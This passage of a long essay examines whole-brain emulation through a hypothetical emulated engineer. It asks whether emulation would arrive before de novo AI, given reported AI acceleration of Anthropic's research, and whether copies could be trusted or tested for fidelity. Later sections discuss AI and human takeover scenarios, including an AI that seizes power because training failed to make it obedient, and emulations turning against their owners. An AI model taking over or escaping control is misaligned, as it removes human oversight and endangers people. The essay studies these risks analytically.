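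Shulman answered that the leader needn't rent its copies to anyone. As long as it alone knew how to make them cheaply, it would get far more research for its money than its rivals could, and selling the technology would risk revealing the secret. Borrowed money wouldn't help a rival who had no copies to hire. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how long it can keep the secret and how much the copies can improve in that time. That advantage also begins only when a copy costs less than the engineer it replaces, which by today's estimates is a long way off.

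### A method that keeps improving

Chalmers gives an argument for greater-than-human intelligence that doesn't require anyone to improve emulations very far. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of Halloran is more like Halloran but no more intelligent.

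He thinks emulation would still help people find an extendible method. His example of such a method is machine learning, which people could probably keep extending by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Emulated researchers could work faster and in large groups, and studying their brains would teach people about thought in general. On this view, emulation could lead to more intelligent AI even if the sceptics are right that brains are hard to edit.

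The step from somewhat superhuman to vastly superhuman intelligence needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, twenty generations multiply intelligence nearly sevenfold. If the first gain is 10 per cent but each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Nobody has measured which pattern is closer to the truth for emulated brains.

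Chalmers also notes that only abilities that correlate with design ability would grow explosively. Programming skill might drive the cycle of self-improvement and improve mathematical reasoning too, while leaving wisdom roughly unchanged.

### Handing over to a de novo AI

A copy who couldn't improve her own brain might still be able to design something better than herself. Salamon argues that a world with emulations will therefore go on to develop AI designed from scratch, unless somebody stops the research for good. If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do), simulated researchers could design it sooner.

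In the 2008 exchange, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine researchers who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than people. He asked whether they could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. Studying for a century in eight hours would mean running about 110,000 times faster than a human, but today's chips could run them at only about five times human speed. The copies would also have to wait for training runs, as human researchers do. However, once the new AI was better than the copies at designing AI, further progress would no longer depend on them.

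The company would have its own reasons to replace Halloran. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* points out that an employer wants workers who concentrate on profitable tasks, connect directly to other software, and lack the personhood that would create moral obligations or attract regulators. If emulated brains are easy to modify, employers will keep modifying them until they are no longer emulations. The result would be "neuromorphic" systems, which borrow from the brain's design without reproducing anyone's brain.

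*The Age of Em* predicts a much longer role for emulations, partly because it expects other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Hanson made that estimate in 2016, before today's large language models, and it now looks much too low. A company that already had a capable AI built without copying a brain might never need the emulated employees to design one.

How much of Halloran would survive depends on the route. An edited copy would keep most of her memories and motives, except those that had drifted. In a neuromorphic system, her contribution would shrink as engineers replaced more of her brain, and there might be no clear point at which she was gone. A de novo AI would inherit nothing automatically. As Hanson told Horgan, programmers can write desires directly into a program, whereas emulations inherit theirs. The copies could choose what goals to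 give the AI and what data to train it on, but it would share Halloran's goals only if they managed to build it that way. That could be difficult, because her expertise was in distributed computing, and Salamon compares designing a powerful AI that preserves what people care about to threading a needle.

Salamon hopes that emulations would have time to do this carefully. If the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and its copies ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time. At five times human speed they would have 20 years, which would still be useful if the company didn't spend them trying to extend its lead. The choice of copies would also matter, because if the company had first put Halloran through ten rounds of selection on timed programming problems, the AI's goals would come from a mind that had already drifted from hers.

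## Would an emulation come before other advanced AI?

An emulation probably would not come first. By late 2026, AI built from scratch was already speeding up research at one of the companies developing it, and nobody had emulated even a worm. If copies of Ruth Halloran ever start work, the world will probably already have AI that can do her job, and that AI may have built the copies.

### Why emulation once looked easier

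People who expected emulations first had two main reasons. One was that the brain is a working example. Halloran's brain can do research, so a sufficiently accurate copy could too, whereas in the 1990s nobody knew whether any existing approach to AI would lead to general intelligence. The other was that copying a brain takes measurement more than insight, which is the idea behind Hanson's comparison with porting software. Engineers can plan for better microscopes and cheaper computers in a way that nobody could plan the discovery of how thinking works.

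Emulation might also arrive suddenly. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant compares emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people could improve their lock-picking tools for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then get all of it at once. So a field that looks far behind could still finish first. But this is most likely when only one obstacle remains, and emulation researchers still lack cheap brain maps, reliable update rules and a convincing emulation of any animal.

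The older forecasts may still prove right about emulation itself. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that it might arrive around the middle of this century, and Bostrom gave a similar date in his 2014 book. In a 2013 paper, Daniel Eth, Juan-Carlos Foust and Brandon Whale thought it likely that somebody would succeed by 2063.

Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and allowed more than one answer. Of the respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose whole-brain emulation, but none of those from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

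The case for emulation was incomplete because AI could also advance without a theory of thought. Engineers train a large network on a lot of data, and it acquires abilities that nobody designed or can fully explain. They can plan for more data and computing power, much as emulation researchers can plan for better microscopes. AI research also has far more money. According to estimates in the LessWrong memo on running costs, emulation research receives tens of millions of dollars a year at most, while AI research and development receives $100 billion to $200 billion.

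### How much AI research does AI already do?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, Campbell reported the company's claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from below 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is partly Claude's assessment of itself.

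That 26 per cent could also be the easiest part of the research. It is more useful to know whether the company's models are improving faster than before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied this question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

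Scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The table compares this speedup with Anthropic's own recent estimates, which appear in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

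| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | less than 2 times |
| Anthropic, on releasing Opus 5.5 in September | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, on releasing Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

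METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the current acceleration in AI progress. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One of these may have been the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credits them with the faster progress it found on three of four measures.

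There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

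Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress as a threshold if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. On 10 November the company declared that it had met this threshold. Zinner reports that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. The evidence therefore supports about a year of progress at roughly double the old pace at one company, but it doesn't yet show that the doubling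 will last.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even this implies a much larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Models improve through more training computation and through better software. Suppose each used to supply half the improvement, and only software progress has sped up. For the total to double, software must improve three times as fast:

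$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 2$

Software progress depends on researchers' labour $L$ and on computing power for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to $\sqrt{LC}$, so tripling progress without extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour, and raises this to about ten because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

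Her answer depends heavily on the square root. If progress were proportional to $L^{0.7}$, the same tripling would take only about five times the labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Still, if Cotra is even roughly right, AI has already helped Anthropic's researchers about as much as a thousand copies of Halloran might help a department of 100, since on the earlier figures those copies would produce about six times as much as the department.

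Maximilian Schons, by contrast, expects the first human emulation "likely in the next few decades", rather than in the next few years. He wrote in his Asimov Press essay that he took up the subject mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, but is now less certain it would help because AI is developing so fast. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Even if it missed that target by ten years, the AI researcher might still arrive before the first human emulation. Emulating a particular employee would probably take longer than producing that first emulation.

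The arrival dates of advanced AI and emulation are also linked. If better AI speeds up neuroscience, as Karnofsky expects, emulation will arrive early only because advanced AI arrived first.

### If AI builds the emulation

The LessWrong memo estimates how long emulation would take once AI had reached or passed human level. Such AI could design the experiments and trace the neurons at very little cost. The physical work would remain, and its three stages mostly have to happen in order.

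1. Learn the update rules. Laboratories grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, then kill them and examine what has changed. The neurons take one to three months to mature, however much anyone spends. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. Computer simulations of the molecules could replace some of this work, but with today's methods each one costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a laboratory measurement.
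2. Practise on mice. A team can scan a person only once, so it would first want to emulate at least one complete mouse and check that it was recording every molecule that matters. Even if each attempt took only two months, this stage would add several months.
3. Scan the person. Robots or technicians cut the brain into about 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide, then expand, stain and photograph them. Each cube takes four or five days to process. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in three months would take four times as many.

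The author estimates that the work would take six months in total if everything worked the first time and somebody spent about $10 billion on equipment. More realistically, it would take over a year, and a careful team might also want to practise on monkeys.

Six months looks too short. Factories now make only a few hundred research microscopes of roughly this kind a year, so making 16,000 would take several decades at that rate. The author considers building them a modest industrial project, and manufacturers could start while the laboratories were still working on the update rules. Testing would be harder to speed up, because the company would have to run a copy of Halloran through a year of experience to learn whether she still thought normally afterward.

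Halloran wouldn't have to live until emulation became possible. If the company preserved her brain well enough when she died, the brain could be kept until AI worked out how to read it.

By then, however, de novo AI might already have taken over the company's research. The memo's author thinks AI is unlikely to stop improving just when it can build emulations, so copies of Halloran would probably start work alongside much better AI researchers. Brains run on slow chemistry, and much of their capacity evolved for tasks that have little to do with abstract thought. An emulation reproduces those limitations and needs thousands of chips to do so. Engineers might find a far cheaper way to run a brain, but AI that could find those savings could probably make itself cheaper too.

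### A halt on de novo AI

Emulations would matter more if governments stopped companies from building more capable de novo AI until somebody had built an emulation. The industry has discussed something much weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. In a second essay, which thezvi discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, which is an argument for building AI carefully rather than stopping.

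Suppose governments did agree to a halt, and that it was equally likely to collapse in any given month. If such halts last $L$ years on average and an emulation takes $T$ years to build, the chance that the halt survives long enough is

$P = e^{-T/L}$

| Average length of halt | Emulation takes 1 year | Emulation takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | almost 0% |
| 5 years | 82% | 2% |
| 20 years | 95% | 37% |

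The one-year column assumes that AI of at least human level is available to do the neuroscience. If governments stopped AI development before such AI existed, emulation might take decades, and the halt would have to last that long. If they stopped it later, companies would already have AI that could do research as well as Halloran. Her copies would still compete with that AI unless the halt also restricted how companies used it.

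The memo's author thinks early spending on emulation would make little difference, guessing that $100 million spent now would bring a later emulation forward by about a third of a month. This would raise the chance of finishing in time by less than one percentage point, even in the most favourable case, where a halt lasts as long on average as the emulation takes to build. The author also guesses that the chance of a world that both needs emulations and agrees to a halt is about 1 per cent.

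An emulation could also be valuable without a halt if a decision required human judgement, or the judgement of one particular person. Halloran's company might want to know whether she would have released a system she designed, and a more intelligent AI might not be an acceptable substitute for her. Some people hope that emulations could spend a very long time considering what humanity should value. The memo's author doubts that this would matter early on, because researchers can interview living people without killing them. Long reflection is also especially hard to emulate, since small errors in the update rules would have more time to accumulate. The case for emulation is stronger when the person has died, or when other people need many more hours of her judgement than she can give.

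### AI built from partial knowledge of the brain

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that promoting emulation might lead to neuromorphic AI first, because researchers could learn enough about the brain to build it before they knew enough to copy anybody. For example, a team studying the hippocampus might discover how people remember an event after experiencing it once, and build the same mechanism into an AI. The team would not need Halloran's memories to do this, and the AI would not inherit her motives. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises Bostrom as arguing that an AI based on only a few insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

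AI research has so far borrowed little from neuroscience. An appendix to the LessWrong memo, mostly written by Claude, classifies 20 important advances in machine learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced only two of them, the original idea of a neural network and a 1989 design for recognising images. It weakly influenced five and had no influence on the other 13. On this basis, the appendix estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The historical average would be a poor guide, though, if AI development stalled and the missing idea could be found by studying the brain.

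Bostrom's warning would matter most if governments banned ordinary AI development but allowed emulation research, because neuromorphic AI would then be an obvious way around the ban. Negotiators would have to decide how closely a model must reproduce a particular brain to count as an emulation, and inspectors would need a way to check.

### What would change the order

For emulation to come first without a halt, AI progress would probably have to stall for decades. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it is not confident, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. A long stall would be more plausible if a later assessment found that the speed-up had disappeared and that AI still couldn't supply the most important ideas. But recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. thezvi notes, for example, that the AI researcher Ryan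 Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The memo's author thinks that spending on the scale of AI investment would make emulation arrive meaningfully sooner, but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI arrives. Schons thinks the first emulations of flies or larval fish could arrive within years. If one of them learned from experience as the real animal does, and researchers had needed only a million measurements to get the update rules right, a human emulation would look much closer.

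An emulated mouse that could navigate a maze only the original had learned would be even stronger evidence. If someone built one while AI still depended on people for its main ideas, emulation might have a real chance of coming first.

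## Would a copy of a trusted person deserve the same trust?

A copy of Ruth Halloran would deserve much of the trust her colleagues placed in her if the copying worked and the company gave the copy roughly her old job. If the company put a thousand copies in charge of its research, her record would be a much weaker guide to how they would behave, because nobody had seen how she behaved with that much power.

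### Why people expect to trust a copy

Bostrom argued in 2014 that emulation could be a safer route to AGI than the alternatives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) includes two of his reasons. People have long experience of working out what other people want, so they and an emulation should be able to reason about each other. An emulation should also have roughly human motives, because it comes from a human. Salamon similarly calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AI.

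Many humans are untrustworthy, but Halloran's colleagues watched her work for thirty years and know she usually reports her own mistakes. A newly trained AI has no comparable history.

A copy of Halloran would also have familiar faults. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion between the researcher known as davidad, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host, one participant observes that when human minds go wrong, they usually do so in recognisably human ways. A manager who has worked with Halloran can probably tell when she is exhausted or resentful, and would look for the same signs in a copy.

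Many people doubt that anyone can align an AI much more capable than they are, meaning get it to want what its makers or users want. The online essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that alignment between a weaker mind and a stronger one must be possible, because a faster emulation of a person could want nearly the same things as that person. Its author expects a typical emulation to care at least a little about its original, and to protect her even if it came to rule the world. He offers little argument for this beyond how he thinks he would feel himself.

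Even if he is right, that wouldn't help much here. Halloran is dead, so the copy has no original to protect, and a copy's affection for its original is different from concern for strangers.

### Plans that rely on a trusted copy

davidad's plan is to upload researchers who work on AI safety and run them faster. The discussion's host compares this with OpenAI's Superalignment proposal, which was to build an automated alignment researcher, but thinks people might have better grounds for trusting an upload than a language model. davidad said it was the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

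Salamon and Shulman wanted emulations to design safe AI. Salamon suggests that an organisation could test an emulated person repeatedly, restarting from a saved state each time, then give the copies narrow roles in which their behaviour was predictable. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate at any time, and accepts that moral objections might rule out her proposal.

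A more ambitious plan is to enhance a decent person step by step until she is superhuman. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expresses hope that emulations could eventually work out how to improve themselves without losing their values, since they would at least start with good ones. In the meantime, it favors having them do safety research a hundred times faster than people can. It says this would probably require a pause in more dangerous kinds of AI development.

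These plans depend heavily on who is emulated first. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) urges great care in choosing that person, because the emulation will start with their character and values. Halloran's company chose her for her skill with large computations. If it had asked for volunteers, they would have had to accept a scan that destroys the brain, so they might have been unusually tolerant of risk.

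*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that supplied the running costs used earlier, is sceptical of all these plans. By its figures, a hundred copies running at five times human speed would cost $35 billion a year. The author also thinks that enhancing someone would change her brain much more than the drugs that already alter personality do. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that other developers could use partial emulations dangerously, a version of Bostrom's warning about neuromorphic AI.

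### A copy that is slightly wrong

Trust in Halloran applies to a copy only if the copying preserved whatever made her trustworthy. A copy that remembered everything and spoke normally but had worse judgement would be much harder to reject than an obviously broken one.

Neurologists have seen this kind of damage in living people. *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes a patient known as EVR, who lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. He had been a successful professional and a respected member of his community. After the operation he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, went bankrupt in a reckless business venture and divorced twice. A copy of Halloran with a similar fault might do very well in an interview about software, so the interview could miss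 the fault.

Small errors in simulated brain chemistry can also change character, as wine and thyroid hormone do in people. The memo's author expects an emulation with slightly wrong update rules to resemble someone who has been taking a drug for months, and thinks it quite possible that an upload would be "effectively drunk or insane".

A copy could be faulty because a wiring map mostly leaves out the proteins in the neurons' membranes. A participant in the davidad discussion gave about a 70 per cent chance that these proteins would be an obstacle. If the company guessed the proteins wrongly, every copy it started from the same saved state would have the same fault, so comparing the copies wouldn't reveal it.

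In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively suggest that it might be safer to scan people before anyone fully understands the brain, because the world would start with more emulations. This might spread power more widely, but it would also mean making copies when nobody knew enough to recognise a subtle fault.

### A life that nobody has lived

Even if the copying were perfect, the first copy would wake up in circumstances that no human has ever experienced, and Halloran's record covers only the circumstances she lived in.

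Speed would isolate her from everyone except other copies. At five times human speed, the 64 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning would last more than 13 days for her. If the people she loved called once a week, she would wait five weeks between calls. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that much higher speeds could drive someone insane; at 10,000 times human speed, a day would last 27 years.

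A copy of Halloran would also change sooner than she would. In the comments on the essay, one reader says that his values have changed over the past ten years, so a faster copy would soon diverge from him. The author replies that people usually approve of how their values have changed. The reader thinks this proves little, since people judge their old values by their new ones. A copy running at five times human speed would live through ten years in two, and might then disagree with Halloran about important things. Restarting it from the saved state would undo these changes but also discard everything the copy had learned.

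Halloran had one marriage, one bank account and one reputation. After copying, a thousand people would remember the same wedding, and at most a few of them could go back to that life. Existing customs don't settle which copies should go back, or whether one copy is responsible for another's promises.

The copies would also belong to the company, or at least run on machines that it owned. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might turn against its original and try to take its old life back. Halloran's copies might turn against the company for the same reason. This wouldn't require any fault in the copying, because the original Halloran would probably have resisted too. Saad (2025) recommends considering the moral consequences of how such systems are developed, well before they exist. The company's treatment of its copies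 would matter morally, and it would also affect how far the company could trust them.

Deletion would weaken another support for honesty. Suppose Halloran could gain something by hiding a mistake, and being caught would cost her an amount $c$ on every later day of her career. If she has a probability $p$ of still being there each following day, the expected cost is

$c\,(p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots) = \dfrac{c\,p}{1-p}$

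With $p$ at 0.999, Halloran would lose 999 times $c$ by hiding the mistake. With $p$ at 0.5, she would lose only $c$, and a copy who knew she would be deleted that night would lose nothing. If Halloran was honest because she cared about the truth, the size of the loss makes no difference. But her record can't show how much of her honesty came from character and how much from having a career to protect.

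### More power than anyone has tested

When Halloran was alive, her colleagues trusted her to write software, admit mistakes and keep a few secrets. If she had behaved badly, a manager could have dismissed her and a court could have punished her. Copies of her who controlled the company's research might be able to prevent dismissal or punishment, so the company would have to decide separately whether to trust them with that control.

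Some readers of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* object that accurate copies of certain people would be dangerous. One describes a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on anyone else. Another argues that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history. The author would begin with more than ten people, chosen carefully, who could enforce rules on any who turned out badly. Halloran's company has copied only her, so every copy would share any serious moral fault she has.

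It would help to know whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like. The most famous study, Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is a poor guide. Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 male students to be guards or prisoners, and stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. Thibault Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, found archival evidence that the organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (2006), in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, reported a similar study with 15 men, in which the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

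In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues used games with real money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers received, and could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders with more followers or more freedom of choice were more likely to do this. In a second study, of 240 people, honest leaders behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

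Evidence also suggests that the effect of power depends on the person. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, Katherine DeCelles, Scott DeRue and colleagues (2012) surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students. The students wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day, then chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Among those who wrote about power, students who saw being moral as central to who they were took about 5.5 points, while those who cared less about it took about 7.5. After writing about an ordinary day, both groups took between 6.5 and 7.

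Writing a paragraph is a weak substitute for having power, and brief exercises like this have a mixed record. In a study of 42 people, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010, *Power Posing*) reported that holding a dominant posture for two minutes changed hormone levels and made people take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015, *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*) tried it with 200 people, who said they felt more powerful but showed neither effect.

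Elections offer a way to test whether real power changes people. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compared Indian politicians who won elections with the runners-up and found that the winners' wealth grew about 3 to 5 per cent a year faster. The comparison included very close elections, in which the winners and runners-up were probably similar beforehand, so holding office seems to have made a difference. It may, however, have given the winners new opportunities without changing their characters.

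Whichever explanation is right, some people behave worse once they have power, and past honesty only partly protects against this. Halloran's conscientiousness counts in her favour, but the leaders in these games controlled small sums for a short time, while her copies might control a company's research for years.

### Is a copy safer than other AI?

The memo questions whether a human emulation would be more trustworthy than AI. Researchers already have much better access to the internal states of language models than to those of a living brain, and by the time anyone makes an emulation, they will have put far more work into designing and testing language models. Even a perfect copy of a good person might not stay good in the strange circumstances of being an emulation.

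The advantage in access might shrink because engineers could record every neuron in an emulation as it ran. They would still have less practice interpreting the recordings, and a thousand one-hour tests of Halloran would cost $8 million.

An AI's motives might be much stranger than a person's. *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, an online discussion of an essay with the same title, mentions a system that learned to identify rulers when its trainers wanted it to identify tumours. Researchers worked out what had gone wrong, but one participant expects the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand. By contrast, if Halloran's copy started to neglect her work, her old manager would have some idea why.

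Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, disagrees that the human is the safer choice. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish, and that ordinary life does too when nobody is watching. Developers can reward an AI for being kind and monitor it far more closely than society monitors a person. The AI systems he knew at the time seemed to him nicer and more patient than most people.

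He accepts that the average AI isn't the right comparison, because an AI that has seized power probably has worse values than average, but he thinks the same is true of a person who has seized power. He thinks such people are more likely to be narcissistic or ruthless, and that a person is more likely than an AI to act from revenge or sadism. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he describes the essay as a rough research note.

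An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. In it, the values of people and AI systems are scored so that higher is better, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 3, because nobody knows much about what values future systems will have.

| | Average score | Average after a takeover, if bad values cause it | Average after a takeover, if disregard for rules causes it |
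|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | −3.6 | 0.1 |

In the third column, anyone with a score below −2 seizes power. AI systems do worse there, despite their better average, because more of them have extreme scores. In the last column, the same proportions seize power, but those who do are the ones with the least respect for rules. Low respect for rules has a correlation of 0.6 with bad values in people and only 0.2 in AI. Davidson thinks the last column is closer to the truth. An AI might take over because its training failed to make it obedient, even though the training made it care about people.

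His critics reply that an AI is much more likely than a human to cause human extinction, because hardly anyone wants everybody else dead. Most people want love, respect or at least fear from others, and a world under a bad ruler might still improve as long as humanity survives. Another participant points out that no human has ever had absolute power, because past conquerors needed other people's cooperation. A ruler with advanced AI might not need it.

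That reply applies even more strongly to an emulation. Halloran's copies could staff a company by themselves, and perhaps eventually a government. They wouldn't need farmland or clean air, and they might not need companionship from anyone else. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that very capable uploads could end up taking all the income that biological people lived on, which they could do without hating anybody.

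Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation depends largely on how and when it arrives. They think it would be safer if it came sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. They also think much depends on computer security. Even if every copy of Halloran were as trustworthy as she was, anyone who stole her saved state could run her on their own machines and lie to her about who she was working for.

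The choice between Halloran and an ordinary AI may also depend on the job. Davidson expects AI for counselling or teaching to receive a lot of training in kindness, because it will deal with people all day. AI for research and development may receive only a little, and most of its training may reward it for finishing tasks. Halloran's company wants somebody to run its research, so the AI it would otherwise use is one of the kinds Davidson trusts least.

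## How could anyone check the copy?

The company could test a copy of Ruth Halloran far more thoroughly than any employer can test a person, because it could restart the copy from the same saved state as often as it liked. It would still struggle to rule out rare faults. It would need to check whether the copy is faithful to Halloran, what the copy wants, and whether the copy now at work is still the one it approved. These questions need separate tests, because a perfectly faithful copy may have a motive that nobody noticed in Halloran, and a copy with excellent motives may change after a year's work.

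### Is the copy faithful to Halloran?

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* describes a "personalized Turing test", in which people who knew the emulated person read a set of responses and try to tell whether they came from the person or the emulation. Halloran's old manager would be a good judge. But the scan destroys the brain, so Halloran can't answer new questions alongside the copy, and the company can compare the copy only with what it collected before she died. If nobody tested how she would react to a bribe, for example, the company can't check whether the copy's reaction matches hers.

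One way to check a model, recommended by Zanichelli and colleagues, is to compare it with recordings of brain activity that the modellers didn't use to build it. The most advanced test of this kind, ZAPBench, uses larval zebrafish. A model receives 10 seconds of a fish's brain activity and predicts the next 30, and its score is the average error across more than 70,000 neurons. For Halloran, the company would have brief recordings of a few hundred neurons out of 86 billion. These might be enough to detect a gross error, but they would provide almost no evidence about her judgement.

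Behavioural data is easier to collect. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes giving a person a large set of standard psychological tests and giving the emulation the same set afterwards. Some tests measure short-term memory or planning. In others, the rule for sorting a pack of cards changes without warning, and the person has to notice. The set could also include tests of professional skill and personal memories. Fidelity is how closely the two sets of results match. Scoring higher than the original also counts as a mismatch, so if Halloran was dyslexic, her copy should be too.

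The company would also need to know how much Halloran's own scores varied. Suppose she takes 40 tests several times before her death, and the company works out a range for each test that would include 95 per cent of her scores. A perfect copy would still fall outside the range on about two of the 40 by chance, so the company would have reason to worry about ten misses but not about two. Halloran's illness makes this harder, because pain or medication may have affected her scores in her last months.

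Halloran could write down 200 things that she had never told anyone and seal the list. Testing the copy on these private memories would help to tell an emulation from an imitation, and missing memories might also point to a fault in the brain map. Linssen and Koene note that manual proofreading of a fruit fly larva's brain map suggested that it lacked some synapses, and similar omissions in a human brain map could erase or distort memories. But a copy could remember all 200 things and still have poor judgement. The patient EVR had poor judgement despite his high intelligence scores.

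Some differences would appear even if the copying were perfect. Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body could change someone's personality, needs and goals. They suggest running the first tests immediately after the upload, before the person has had time to react. Any mismatch at that point is more likely to come from an error in the copying.

The company could look for other faults without Halloran. A computer updates the emulated neurons in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, the neurons can start firing in sync when they shouldn't. Engineers could run the same saved state with shorter steps or more precise arithmetic and see whether the copy behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it until the differences became noticeable. This would show which shortcuts are safe,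 but not whether the detailed model had left out something that mattered in Halloran's brain.

Engineers could also test a reconstruction method before using it on her. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* uses computer-generated neural circuits in which the organisers know every cell and connection. Researchers try to reconstruct a circuit from simulated data, and the organisers compare its structure, activity and behaviour with the original. Carboncopies argues that it is very hard to judge a method on real tissue, where nobody knows the true circuit. But artificial tissue contains only the features its designers thought of. If some of Halloran's knowledge depends on a molecule they left out, a method could score perfectly on the challenge and still fail on her.

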